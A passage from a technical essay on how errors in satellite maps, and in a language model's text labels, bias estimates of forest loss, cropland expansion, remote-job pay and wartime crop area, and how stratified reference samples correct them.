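| Pixel count | 1,906 | 1,761 | +54% |
| Sample-based estimate | 1,934 ± 136 | 1,568 ± 152 | +35% ± 16 points |
| False alarms on the map | about 301 | about 439 | about +143% |
| Clear-cuts the map missed | about 326 | about 247 | about +26% |

In the first period, false alarms and missed clear-cuts nearly cancelled out, so the pixel count was almost right. In the second, false alarms exceeded missed clear-cuts by more than 190,000 hectares. Many of these false alarms were probably thinnings, since the share of mapped loss in places that had lost less than half of their tree cover rose from 16% to 25%. The correction removed about a third of the reported increase. The interval for the corrected increase, 19% to 51%, excludes both zero and the original 54%.

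The team also defended its use of the map by saying that nobody had documented the 2015 change. Palahí and colleagues had written that the map's website advised against trend analysis. The team replied that the warning concerned only comparisons across an earlier change, in 2011. The guidance users had at the time supports this. In *Caveats to the 2016 Tree Cover Loss Data, Explained*, Global Forest Watch, which distributes the map, described one algorithm for 2001–2010 and another for 2011–2016. In *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest*, Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini pointed to studies of Norway, Guyana, Japan and the whole world in which researchers had found the same jump between 2015 and 2016 and had not suspected the map either.

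The providers described the change on 28 April 2021, the day the reply appeared. Weisse and Potapov (2021), in *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data*, confirmed that detection had improved, particularly from 2015, and that the newer data were more sensitive to selective logging in European forests. They recommended using a sample of points to estimate trends. The usage notes in the University of Maryland's *Global Forest Change 2000–2020* advise against using pixel counts for definitive area estimates. They also warn that nobody had fully validated the results since Landsat 8 came into use, and a version of this warning dates from 2015.

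So the team had good reason to be surprised by the change. But a reference sample from each period would have revealed it even without documentation, and published guidance had recommended such samples for years.

### What field crews found

In 2022 Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues, in *Harvested area did not increase abruptly*, compared the map with field records from the national forest inventories of Finland and Sweden. These are permanent surveys in which crews revisit fixed plots every five years. The crews remeasure the trees, record the type of any logging and estimate when it took place. The comparison used 125,150 observations from about 44,000 plots.

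For each year, Breidenbach and colleagues calculated how much of the area that crews had recorded as final felling (mostly clear-cutting) the map had also detected, as a share. They did the same for thinning. This share, r in the formula above, rose abruptly in both countries after 2015. The area of final felling that the map detected stayed fairly stable, while the area of thinning it detected grew considerably.

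They then estimated what the map would have shown if detection had not improved, by applying the average detection rate from before the change to 2016–2018. The abrupt increase disappeared. They wrote that the mapped increases of 54% in Finland and 36% in Sweden were overestimates of 188% and 851%, respectively.

Finland's overestimate of 188% means that the reported increase was 2.88 times the corrected one, so the corrected increase is 54 ÷ 2.88, or about 19%. Sweden's overestimate of 851% gives a corrected increase of 36 ÷ 9.51, or about 4%. The correction is about the same size in both countries, 35 percentage points for Finland and 32 for Sweden. Sweden's overestimate is a much larger percentage because its corrected increase is so close to zero.

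The 19% and 4% figures are also not estimates of how much logging grew, because the corrected areas still contain false alarms and thinnings. Breidenbach and colleagues note that estimating the actual harvest would take further calculations. They give no margin of error for the two overestimates. For final fellings alone, their yearly standard errors imply a margin of roughly ±23 percentage points on the change in Finland and ±16 in Sweden, if the years are independent. These margins are wide because even 125,000 observations include few fellings in any one year.

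The 54% for Finland is also a different figure from the 54% in the Commission team's reply, which is for both countries together. The original article used a longer comparison period, 2004–2015, for individual countries, which probably explains why the figures don't match.

### Which reference data to trust

Breidenbach and colleagues also objected that the Commission team's new sample relied partly on Landsat images, which they concluded cannot validate a map made from Landsat. The analysts had used sharp images to decide whether a pixel had lost its trees, but they had often needed Landsat images to decide when. If a felling from 2014 became clear in Landsat images only in 2016, the map and the analyst would both have the wrong year, and the two would count as agreeing in the error matrix.

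This is stricter than the guidance from Olofsson and colleagues, who allow such an overlap if the analysts are more accurate than the classifier. An analyst may well be more accurate about whether trees have gone but no better about the year, which matters a great deal in a dispute over a trend. If clear-cutting in the two countries had really grown by 10%, then to make it look like 35% the analysts would have had to assign to the second period about 176,000 hectares felled in the first, or 8% of the first period's total.

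The Commission team replied in 2022 that Landsat 8 had been working since 2013, so the satellite had not changed in 2016. The team said the map's algorithm had become more sensitive instead, which could not affect a person looking at the images. Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues replied in print that nobody had shown the algorithm to be the only cause. They added that the analysts had worked from composites of several images, in which cloud can lead them to record the wrong year.

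The two sets of reference data differ on whether the map got better at detecting clear-cuts. In the Commission team's sample, the map found 83% of clear-cuts in the first period and 84% in the second, while the inventories show a sharp improvement. The sample can't settle the question by itself, because one would expect a stable rate if the map had always been good at finding clear-cuts, but also if the analysts had repeated the map's dating mistakes.

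The Commission team also listed weaknesses in the inventory plots. Loggers clear only 1% to 2% of the forest in a year, so a survey with evenly spread plots will catch few fellings, and the most recent years had the fewest observations. Crews return to the plots only every five years, so the felling dates are uncertain. The map and the field records agreed on the year at only 35% of the plots in Finland and 20% in Sweden. Breidenbach and colleagues had dealt with this by using the map's year wherever both sources recorded a felling, which the Commission team called circular.

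Breidenbach and colleagues answered that borrowing the map's dates could only make the map look more accurate. They pointed out that a stratified sample is more efficient but isn't required, and that the inventories had enough plots without one. They also rejected a claim that they had ignored false alarms, which their graphs show as a separate series. In their original paper, they concede that the borrowed dates could bias an estimate of harvested area. Both checks therefore used at least some dates from Landsat. The inventories provide the stronger evidence on whether loggers had cut a plot and how heavily, because crews measured the trees on site.

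### What is settled, and what later estimates add

Both sides accept that the map became more sensitive after 2015 and that this inflated the reported increase. They also recommend combining such maps with reference data. Grassi and colleagues describe the original results as "partly rectified".

Researchers still disagree about whether clear-cutting in Finland and Sweden rose by about a third or by much less. The evidence is thinner for the rest of the EU because the Commission team's new sample covered only those two countries. *Recent increase in European forest harvests as based on area estimates* (Picard, Leban and Guehl, 2021) found no basis for concluding that the harvest in France had grown.

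Grassi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict with official statistics is a misunderstanding, because their study measured only clear-cuts and the statistics cover all logging. By their estimate, clear-cuts supply 45% to 50% of the EU's harvest. This difference in coverage can't explain the whole gap. If clear-cuts supplied half of the harvest and grew by 69% while the total grew by 6%, all other logging would have had to fall by 57%. If the increase in clear-cuts was a third smaller, as the new sample suggests, other logging would still have had to fall by about a third. The official figures are also uncertain and may understate wood use by up to 20%.

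The Commission team had a better answer on storms and insects. It had attributed far too little timber to natural disturbances, but the shortfall was almost the same in both periods: it estimated 6.3 million cubic metres a year in the first, when countries reported 41.7 million, and 31.7 million in the second, when they reported 66.6 million. Both sources therefore show an increase of about 25 million. A constant error cancels out when one period is subtracted from the other, but an error that changes, as the map's detection rate did, is counted as part of the trend.

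Later work suggests that logging did increase, but mostly gradually. Turubanova, Potapov and colleagues (2023), in *Tree canopy extent and height change in Europe, 2001–2021*, built a more consistent series of maps because the old one could not be used to measure trends. They found that Europe's tree canopy shrank after 2016 and linked the decline to both harvesting and natural disturbances. Lapac (2026), in *Europe's carbon sinks under pressure*, describes a study from the Technical University of Munich in which yearly biomass loss per hectare of forest was 46% higher from 2018 to 2023 than from 1985 to 2017. The researchers blame the sharp rise mainly on drought and bark beetles, and call the growth in timber harvesting steady but moderate. They attribute 17% of the loss before 2018 and 23% since then to natural causes, which implies that losses from forest management rose by about 35%.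 A gradual increase over four decades could produce that difference without a sudden surge.

The largest new sample is in *A European forest disturbance database for robust area estimation and map validation* (Senf, Wieland-Glasmann and colleagues, 2026). Interpreters studied 35,000 sites in 35 countries for every year from 1985 to 2023. In Northern Europe, the share of forest disturbed each year by logging or natural causes averaged 0.79% to 0.88%, and it very probably rose, by 0.02 to 0.09 percentage points per decade. These figures don't separate logging from natural causes or test the jump of 2016.

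Senf and colleagues estimate from a sample that 26.5 million hectares of European forest were disturbed from 2001 to 2018. The Global Forest Change map shows about a third less, and four other maps range from 27% below the estimate to 35% above it. An earlier sample from the same research group gave 38.2 million hectares, more than 40% above the new figure. For the new sample, interpreters again worked mainly from Landsat images and followed them where they conflicted with sharper pictures in Google Earth, so the 2022 objection also applies to the newest reference data.

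## Cropland expansion in the United States: change in the land or in the map

American researchers have argued since at least 2013 about how much grassland farmers are ploughing up for crops, and the ethanol industry has a large stake in the answer. The Renewable Fuel Standard, which Congress expanded in 2007, requires fuel companies to blend biofuel into what they sell, much of it corn ethanol. Ploughing grassland releases carbon from the soil, so enough new cropland could cancel ethanol's climate advantage over petrol. As in the European logging dispute, much of the evidence came from a map that was improving while researchers used it to measure change.

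### A map that kept finding more cropland

The Cropland Data Layer is the US Department of Agriculture's annual crop map. Since 2008 it has covered the 48 contiguous states in 30-metre pixels. The department trains a classifier on satellite images and field data from its Farm Service Agency to label each pixel as a particular crop or another land cover. USDA NASS, the department's statistics service, publishes the map and warns that counting pixels usually gives a smaller crop area than the official estimates. The service refers users to Czaplewski's article and Gallego's review for the reasons.

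However, the share of cropland that the map missed was shrinking. In south-central Iowa, where much of the farmland is marginal, the map contained just over 80% of the corn and soybean acreage in 2008 and nearly all of it in 2012, according to Pritsolas and Pearson's *Critical Review of Supporting Literature on Land Use Change*. That improvement alone would have made an unchanged crop area appear to grow by nearly a quarter.

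The national figures show the same problem. Pates, Hendricks and Lark (2025), in *Misclassification Error in Remote Sensing Matters*, report that cropland on the unadjusted map grew by around 20 million acres (about 8 million hectares) from 2008 to 2010. In the National Resources Inventory, the department's survey of land use at fixed sample points, the growth was less than 5 million acres.

Even without a trend in accuracy, mapping errors create false changes both to and from cropland. The 2020 map correctly identified 98.3% of cropland and 94.3% of other land. Pates and colleagues calculate that if the errors were independent, 29% of fields would have at least one wrong label over nine years. Far fewer fields permanently switch between crops and other uses.

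### How Lark and colleagues cleaned the map

In 2015, Tyler Lark, Meghan Salmon and Holly Gibbs estimated that 7.34 million acres became cropland between 2008 and 2012 and 4.36 million acres left crop production, a net expansion of 2.98 million acres. Grassland was the source of 77% of the new cropland.

According to Pritsolas and Pearson, the team merged all the map's classes into crop and non-crop, and used a filter to make stray pixels match their neighbours. They then read each pixel's labels as a five-year sequence, rather than simply subtracting one year's map from another, and compared the start of the sequence with the 2001 and 2006 versions of another federal map, the National Land Cover Database. They dropped patches smaller than about 15 acres and set aside 9.4 million acres that kept switching between crop and non-crop.

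Lark and others extended the cleaned data to 2016 in a study published in 2020. If a field was labeled "crop" in eight years and "non-crop" only in the middle one, they counted it as cropland throughout, because a single odd year is more likely to be a classification error than a real change. This rule can't catch the most important error here, which is existing cropland labeled "non-crop" in 2008 and 2009 and "crop" in every later year. Such a field looks exactly like new cropland, and only a comparison with another source, such as the older federal map, can reveal the mistake.

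The net expansion was also small compared with the possible error. US farmers planted 311 million acres in 2013, so if the share of cropland that the map detected rose by one percentage point, the map would show about 3 million acres of expansion that hadn't happened.

### The critics, and a sample of 150 points

Two of the main criticisms appear on the website of the Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol industry's trade group. Dunn, Mueller and Eaton (2015) called the work careful and thorough in *Comments on Cropland expansion outpaces agricultural and biofuel policies*, but objected that it offered no statistical proof that combining the two maps had made the results more accurate. The three worked at Argonne National Laboratory, the University of Illinois at Chicago and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and they named no funder in their comments.

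Dunn and colleagues pointed out that the crop map was least accurate in some of the states with the most apparent conversion, such as North and South Dakota. The older federal map was also a weak check, since its accuracy was below 40% for land entering or leaving agriculture. They also compared aerial photographs of several supposed hot spots and found little beyond isolated tree removal and minor conversions. But they didn't choose these places at random, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the national total was false. They called this analysis preliminary.

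The association hired Pritsolas and Pearson, of Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, to write the second criticism. They argued that some of the reported expansion might be "false change" caused by improvements in the map. In Iowa, the department's crop statistics showed a net increase of 38,000 acres from 2008 to 2012, while Lark's team had reported 263,468. The two figures are comparable only if the larger one is also net, with land that went out of crops subtracted.

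A random sample is a better test, and Wright and colleagues had already used one for a study published in 2017. They compared Lark's cleaned map with aerial photographs at 150 points chosen by stratified random sampling. The table below shows the results as reported by Pritsolas and Pearson, who considered the description of this check ambiguous. The last column is calculated from their figures.

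| | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy | Error in the mapped total | Mapped total, corrected (million acres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cropland | 70.4% | 72.7% | 3% too high | 7.34 → about 7.1 |
| Abandoned cropland | 43.2% | 97.5% | 125% too high | 4.36 → about 1.9 |

About three in ten acres of mapped new cropland were false, but the map missed almost as much real new cropland, so the total was nearly right. Most of the land mapped as abandoned cropland was also false, and the map missed very little real abandonment, so that total was too high. Correcting both totals raises the net expansion from 2.98 million acres to about 5.2 million. On this evidence, errors in the cleaned map hid some of the expansion, the opposite of what the critics suspected.

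The corrected figure is rough. Even with 150 points in the mapped new cropland alone, the 70.4% would have a margin of about 7 percentage points on either side, and the amount of conversion the map missed is even harder to estimate. Pritsolas and Pearson also objected that Wright and colleagues had applied one correction for abandoned land to the whole country, although the map's errors vary from place to place. A single correction is reasonable for a national total but much less safe for comparing regions, or for comparing land near ethanol refineries with land farther away, which was the purpose of Wright's study.

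### A survey in place of the map

For their 2022 study of the Renewable Fuel Standard, Lark and a larger team took the amount, type and region of converted land from the National Resources Inventory, not the Cropland Data Layer, as they explain in *Reply to Taheripour et al* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022). The argument about false change therefore doesn't apply to their estimate of how much land farmers converted. They did use satellite data to work out the physical characteristics of that land, because the inventory doesn't give the exact locations of its points.

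The study estimated that by 2016 the standard had led to 5.2 million more acres of cropland than there would otherwise have been. This figure comes from an economic model, not a measurement of expansion, and it matches the corrected net figure above only by coincidence. The study also concluded that corn ethanol causes at least 24% more greenhouse gas emissions than petrol, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency had calculated that it causes 21% less.

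Taheripour and colleagues, including Mueller from the 2015 comments, posted a critique on an Argonne website, and Lark's team replied in April 2022. That December, USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022), by the department's own economists, objected mainly to the estimates of carbon lost from the soil and also found no clear link to the fuel standard. Much of the converted land had been in the Conservation Reserve Program, under which farmers retire cropland for 10 to 15 years. The economists calculated that for the study's loss estimates to be right, this land must have stored 4.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre each year, about 12 times the rate in the department's model. In their April reply, Lark and colleagues had defended their carbon figures partly by arguing that land often stays in the programme for more than one contract.

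USDA's figures support a real expansion of cropland, but one much smaller than the 20 million acres on the unadjusted map. The department reproduces inventory data in which a net 4.7 million acres moved from the reserve programme into crops between 2007 and 2012. Pasture gained 1.2 million acres from cropland over the same period, leaving cropland with a net gain of 3.5 million. This is close to Lark's original 2.98 million for 2008–2012, although the inventory figure leaves out farmland lost to building and other uses.

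### When accuracy differs between the places compared

To find out whether ethanol plants cause farmers to grow crops on more land, economists use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much cropland changes near a plant after it opens, then subtract the change over the same period farther away.

Suppose there are 10,000 grassland fields near a plant and 10,000 far from it. In each group, farmers convert 300 fields in the years before the plant opens and 300 in the years after, so the plant has no effect.

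| | Near, before | Near, after | Far, before | Far, after | Apparent effect of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversions | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | None |
| Map overstates by 20% everywhere | 360 | 360 | 360 | 360 | None |
| Map overstates by 50% far from the plant, after it opens | 300 | 300 | 300 | 450 | −1.5 percentage points |

An error that is the same everywhere cancels out here. In the last row, the map begins to detect old cropland far from the plant that it had previously missed, so these fields look like new conversions. The plant then seems to discourage conversion. If it had actually led farmers to convert an extra 150 fields nearby, the map would show no effect.

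Pates and colleagues derive the general rule. Let R be the number of conversions on the map divided by the real number, which equals producer's accuracy divided by user's accuracy. If the real conversion rate is the same in both places and both periods, the false effect is

real rate × [(R near, after − R near, before) − (R far, after − R far, before)].

In the example this is 3% × (0 − 0.5), or −1.5 percentage points.

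They tested the problem on about 5.6 million fields in 13 states, using both the raw Cropland Data Layer and the version that Lark's team had cleaned. The raw map was less accurate in states at the edge of the ethanol-producing region, and its errors and later corrections were more common among the comparison fields. With the raw map, the estimated effect of an ethanol plant on conversion switched between positive and negative from year to year. Plants also seemed to make farmers less likely to keep existing cropland in use, by 8 percentage points when the comparison group was all other fields and by 2 when it was a ring of land around the plants. The ring was probably a better comparison group because the map's accuracy had changed in similar ways on both sides of the ring's inner edge.

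The cleaned map gave positive effects when analyzed with a newer statistical method that allows for plants opening in different years. Plants raised the probability of conversion by about 1.5 percentage points, nearly half the average rate of 3.16%, and the probability of keeping land in crops by 0.1 points. The raw map still gave mixed or negative results with the newer method.

The study clearly shows that the choice of map can reverse an answer, but it is weaker evidence that the cleaned map gives the right answer. Pates and colleagues prefer the cleaned results partly because those results agree with economic theory, and they treat the cleaned map as the truth when they measure the raw map's errors. Gallego's account of the European crop project is a warning against trusting figures because they look plausible. A stronger test would use reference labels from before and after the plants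 opened, for a random sample of fields both near the plants and far from them.

### Missed deforestation in Africa

Gordon, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Estimates of Global Forest Cover Loss*, took such a sample for Global Forest Change, the map at the centre of the European dispute. They start from a formula for the bias that map errors add to an estimated effect:

bias = Cov(ν, X) ÷ Var(X).

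ν is the machine label minus the reference label, and X is the supposed cause of deforestation. Cov is the covariance, which measures whether the errors rise or fall with X, and Var is the variance of X. The bias is the slope of a line fitted to the errors against X, so a labelled sample can estimate it directly. A randomised experiment doesn't remove this bias. If farmers who receive cash payments plant crops that the classifier mistakes for forest, the payments will seem to protect trees.

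To select 2,000 pixels across Africa, the team first used a rough model to estimate each pixel's probability of deforestation, p. They then made the chance of selection proportional to √(p × (1 − p)), the quantity that Neyman allocation uses for whole strata. This concentrated the sample on uncertain pixels, and weighting kept it representative even where the model was wrong. Two people then looked for deforestation at each selected pixel in sharp historical images.

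The map under-predicted deforestation where deforestation was common. Where the rate among neighbouring sampled pixels was 10 percentage points higher, the map's average error (predicted minus actual) was 1.4 to 2.3 points lower, depending on how many neighbours Gordon and colleagues included. The classifier may not be any worse in those places. Deforestation can be missed only where it happens, so a map that missed one-fifth of it everywhere and raised no false alarms would show a drop of about the same size. Such a map would also shrink every estimated effect on deforestation by one-fifth.

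But the misses don't seem to be spread so evenly. WRI's *Data and Methods* warns that the map often misses clearing among small farms, which are more common in sub-Saharan Africa. The overall shortfall may also be large. An earlier article by Tyukavina cites sample-based studies that found almost twice as much tree cover loss in Africa between 2000 and 2010 as the map showed.

A longer paper, *Remote Control* (Gordon, Ayers and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 labels to recheck a study which had found that higher gold prices increase deforestation in places suitable for small-scale mining. The effect estimated with the map's labels was 0.0018 on the paper's scale. The bias estimated from the 2,000 labels was 0.0013, which would leave an effect of 0.0005. But the standard error of the bias was 0.0050, and a combined estimate had an interval from −0.0070 to 0.0083, which includes both zero and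 the original result. The sample was therefore too small to confirm or overturn the published effect.

### Remote jobs that a language model missed

Language models that label text can make the same kind of error. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as fully remote or not, then compared the salaries of the two groups. The model labeled the supposed cause, remote work, and its errors varied with the outcome, pay.

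According to a field that employers fill in, 13% of the jobs were remote, and the model missed 55% of those. When it labeled a job as remote, the text of the posting supported the label about 95% of the time, so an auditor who checked only those postings would have found few errors. But within groups of similar postings, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it found. The model tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and longer postings were usually for better-paid jobs.

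The pay advantage for remote jobs was about 9% using the model's labels and about 16% using the employers' field. Farahat then kept the number of misses the same but chose at random which remote jobs to miss, and the advantage rose to about 14%. So roughly two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest came from how many it missed.

An auditor who read 250 postings at random would find only about 18 missed remote jobs (250 × 13% × 55%). That is too few to measure both how often the model misses remote jobs and how their pay differs. Farahat therefore divides the postings into ten equal groups by how likely the model is to label a job as remote, given its industry, experience level and type of work. Farahat then splits each group by the model's label, making 20 strata, and audits postings from all of them.

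The auditor reads a pilot of 150 to 300 postings to find where the errors are, then uses Neyman allocation to choose where to read more. If the pilot finds no errors among n postings in a stratum, Farahat assumes an error rate of up to 3/n instead of zero. This keeps the auditor from neglecting large strata where errors are rare, like the ones that held the three missed pixels in the deforestation example.

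The readers see the postings in random order, without the salary or the model's label. A person and a second language model each judge every posting and quote the phrase that decided it, and a written rule settles their disagreements. If the text gives no information about remote work, Farahat calculates the result under two assumptions. The final correction, a form of prediction-powered inference, adds the weighted differences between the reference labels and the model's labels to the model's totals in each group. It doesn't require the model's errors to be unrelated to pay.

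In the actual audit of 650 postings, the two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% before applying the rule, mostly because they differed over what counts as remote. Hiding the salaries may also have mattered. The person judged 200 postings both with the salary hidden and with it visible. Decisions to call a job remote were about three times as strongly related to pay when the salary was visible, but the difference is very uncertain with only 200 postings.

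Of the 35,618 unlabelled postings, 28,500 had no keyword suggesting remote work. The readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs, so probably at most 0.9% of the group, or about 250 postings, were remote. After correction, the estimated pay advantage was about 15%, close to the figure from the employers' field. Its interval ran from about 8% to 21%, so the audit alone could not rule out the original 9%. Halving that interval would take about 2,600 readings, and giving the model more postings to label would hardly narrow it.

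## Crop area in war zones, where nobody can visit the fields

In the audit of job postings, auditors could check the readers' decisions against a data field that employers had filled in. Auditors who measure farmland in a war zone often have no such check. They can draw a good random sample, but they can't visit the places in it, so each reference label is one person's reading of a satellite image.

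Ukraine is one of the world's largest sunflower growers. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, martial law suspended compulsory reporting by the farm businesses that make up 85% of producers, and surveys of the remaining small farms stopped too. The suspension lasted until August 2025. Nobody published farm statistics for Russian-held land. In *Crop Statistics using Weighted Area Estimators*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook, Qadir, Wagner and colleagues estimated the country's 2023 sunflower area from satellite images alone.

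### Sunflowers that face the radar

Once sunflowers bloom, their heads stay facing east. The Sentinel-1 satellite sends out radar waves about 5.6 centimetres long, which makes it sensitive to objects the size of a flower head. On its southward passes it crosses Ukraine at about seven in the morning and looks west, so its waves meet the flowers face-on, and vertically polarised waves come back unusually strongly. Maize and soybeans grow in the same months but don't produce this strong return.

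Qadir and colleagues trained a classifier on 42 measures of the radar signal, using labels that people had assigned by looking at images. They divided Ukraine along the front line of July 2023. On each side they sampled 200 pixels from land mapped as sunflower, 200 from other cropland and 100 from the remaining land. Each pixel covered 20 by 20 metres. At least two interpreters labelled every pixel independently, using the radar images, optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites and Google Earth. When their labels differed, they reviewed the pixel together until they agreed.

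| | Government-held land | Russian-held land |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel count (million hectares) | 5.67 | 0.60 |
| Sample-based estimate (million hectares) | 5.99 ± 0.25 | 0.74 ± 0.06 |
| User's accuracy for sunflower | 97% | 99% |
| Producer's accuracy for sunflower | 91% | 80% |

The ± values are one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. The pixel count falls inside that interval for government-held land (5.5 to 6.5 million hectares) but just outside it for Russian-held land (0.62 to 0.86 million hectares).

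Pixel counting underestimated sunflower area by about 5% on Ukrainian-held land and 19% on Russian-held land. The map rarely labeled other land as sunflower, but it missed many sunflower fields. On Russian-held land, the error matrix implies that about five of the 200 pixels sampled from land mapped as other cropland were really sunflower. Each sampled pixel represents about 29,000 hectares, so those five account for nearly all of the correction, much as three missed pixels did in the deforestation example. One wrong label among the 200 would change the estimate by about 4%.

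### When the signal fails

Qadir and colleagues consider their labels equivalent to field observations for identifying sunflower, but give no error rate for the interpreters. The interpreters also relied partly on the same radar signal as the classifier, an overlap of the kind critics objected to in the European logging dispute. If a sunflower field lacks that signal, both may label it maize, and the error matrix will count the label as correct.

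Drought can weaken the signal. Qadir (2023), in *A Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)-Based Generalized Approach for Sunflower Mapping*, tested an earlier version of the method in Ukraine's Mykolaiv region against fields that surveyors had identified from the road. Producer's accuracy was 95% in 2018 and 92% in 2019, but 70% in 2020, when drought made the plants sag and stop facing the same way. The surveyors could still recognize the plants as sunflowers. Interpreters working only from images could have used the optical evidence, but they might have missed some of the same fields.

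The labels also matter for the trend. Qadir estimated the national sunflower area at 7.10 ± 0.45 million hectares in 2021 and 6.75 ± 0.45 million in 2022. NASA Harvest's *First-of-its-kind High Resolution Map of Ukrainian Sunflower Cropland Allows for New Estimates* reported this as a 5% fall, mostly in Russian-occupied regions. If the two estimates are independent, the margin on the difference is about ±0.64 million hectares, so the national fall of 0.35 million could be sampling error. A change in the radar signal between the two years would add error that this margin doesn't include.

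### Planted fields and weeds in Tigray

War began in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020. By June 2021 about 353,000 people there faced catastrophic food shortages, and aid agencies needed to know whether farmers had managed to plant. In *Satellite Data Shows Resilience of Tigrayan Farmers in Crop Cultivation*, Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) mapped cropland in 2020 and 2021 and used the two maps to define four strata: stable cropland, stable non-cropland, gain and loss. From 799 labelled pixels they estimated 1,132,000 ± 133,000 hectares of crops in 2020 and 1,217,000 ± 132,000 in 2021. They treat these margins as confidence intervals; the margins in the Ukrainian study are standard errors. They concluded that farmers had largely kept planting, whereas most studies of other wars had found losses of roughly 15% to 30%.

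Only 8% of the land mapped as lost cropland was really lost, and 59% of the real losses appeared on the map. These rates imply that counting pixels would have given a loss about seven times the sample-based estimate of 49,000 ± 30,000 hectares.

The interpreters had sharper images than the classifier, with pixels of 3 to 5 metres instead of 10. They looked for straight field edges, dark ploughed soil and piles of harvested crops. At least two people labelled each pixel, and a group of experts settled the disagreements.

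Fallow fields were hard to recognise. Researchers from Ghent and Mekelle universities visited 161 fields in August 2021 and found 34 fallow, 20 of them covered in weeds or grass. When Kerner and colleagues plotted the satellite measurements for these fields over the year, the planted and fallow ones looked very similar. They warn that interpreters may have confused the two even in the sharper images.

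A field that farmers abandon in a war may fill with weeds, which interpreters can mistake for crops. If the war left 200,000 hectares unsown and interpreters made this mistake on half of that land, the sample would show a loss of only 100,000 hectares, however many pixels they labelled. Kerner and colleagues accept that such mistakes may partly explain why they measured a small loss. However, a separate study that included interviews on the ground also found that most farmers had managed to plant.

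### Eleven maps of the same fields

A ready-made map cannot replace good reference labels. Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023), in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, compared 11 published maps in eight countries. The table shows how often the maps agreed, as a percentage of all pixels. A pixel counts as split if five or six of the 11 maps show cropland there.

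| Country | All 11 maps agree | All 11 show cropland | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 15.8 | 0.1 | 24.0 |
| Malawi | 21.8 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Togo | 23.8 | 0.2 | 17.0 |
| Uganda | 29.1 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Tanzania | 44.4 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Zambia | 49.5 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Kenya | 60.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Mali | 69.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

Nearly all the land the maps agree on is land without crops. In Rwanda, interpreters found cropland at 43 of 107 randomly chosen points, but the maps agreed on cropland in only one pixel in a thousand. Some of the disagreement arises because the maps differ in definition, age and detail. One map counts orchards and fallow land as cropland, while another counts only annual crops. The maps describe years from 2009 to 2020, and their pixels range from 10 metres to a kilometre.

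The choice of map can change a total severalfold, even between maps with the same 10-metre pixels. In Uganda, the Digital Earth Africa map had a user's accuracy of 29% and a producer's accuracy of 84%, so counting its pixels would give nearly three times the real cropland area. The European Space Agency's WorldCover map had accuracies of 77% and 43%, so counting its pixels would give a little over half the real area. These ratios are rough because the Ugandan sample contained only 26 cropland points.

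Kerner and colleagues also combined the maps by majority vote, and the result was better than most of the individual maps but not all of them. They explain that voting works best when the voters make independent errors and each does better than chance. But some of these maps were closely related, and one was assembled from several others, including three in the comparison. The same conditions apply when several people vote on a reference label.

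### How a wrong reference label biases the total

The stratified estimator corrects the map's errors by treating the reference labels as the truth, so it cannot correct errors in the labels themselves.

In 2018 McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues, in *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators*, worked out the effect. If a class covers a share X of the land, and an interpreter is right with probability r on land inside and outside the class, the estimate will on average be

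X × r + (1 − X) × (1 − r),

and its bias is (1 − 2X) × (1 − r). (The article prints the bias with the opposite sign, but its simulations match the version here.) This is Czaplewski's formula for a map's errors, now applied to a person.

Suppose crops cover 10% of a region and the interpreter is right 95% of the time. The interpreter correctly finds crops on 9.5% of the land and wrongly reports them on another 4.5%, so the estimate averages 14%. The next table shows a typical result from a simple random sample.

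| Labels | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% to 20.8% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 11.8% to 16.2% | No |
| 10,000 | 13.3% to 14.7% | No |

More labels bring the estimate closer to 14%, which is two-fifths too high. They also narrow the sampling margin, so the large sample's margin excludes the true figure, which the small sample's margin included. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise auditors to improve the labelling, rather than add more labels of the same quality, once this bias exceeds the sampling margin.

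Errors in the reference labels distort the estimated areas of rare classes most, as errors in the map do. Tyukavina and colleagues cite an extreme calculation in which the reference labels are 80% accurate and a class covering 0.5% of the land appears to cover 20.3%. In the Ukrainian study, interpreters who wrongly labelled 1% of the other cropland on the Russian-held side as sunflower would add about 57,000 hectares to the sunflower estimate. That is about as large as the published standard error, which doesn't account for such mistakes.

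Interpreters' error rates vary widely with the task. In one American project that Tyukavina and colleagues describe, pairs of interpreters agreed on 88% of labels overall but only 46% for disturbed land. In a Norwegian study cited by McRoberts and colleagues, 12 professionals judged groups of tree species from aerial photographs, and their answers matched field data 31% to 79% of the time.

### Why a second opinion may add little

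If three interpreters each label 90% of pixels correctly and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong on 2.8% of pixels. If they always make the same mistakes, it is wrong on 10%.

McRoberts and colleagues simulated this with 75 pixels from mapped forest and 75 from mapped non-forest. The results below are for a region where forest really covers 82% of the land and the map and each interpreter are 90% accurate.

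| Interpreters | Estimated forest, independent errors | Estimated forest, errors correlated at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| 7 | 81.9% | 77.2% |

Seven interpreters remove almost all the bias if their errors are independent, but about a quarter of it if their errors are strongly correlated. A more moderate correlation, which the article gives as 0.50 in one place and 0.75 in another, did nearly as much harm as a correlation of 0.90.

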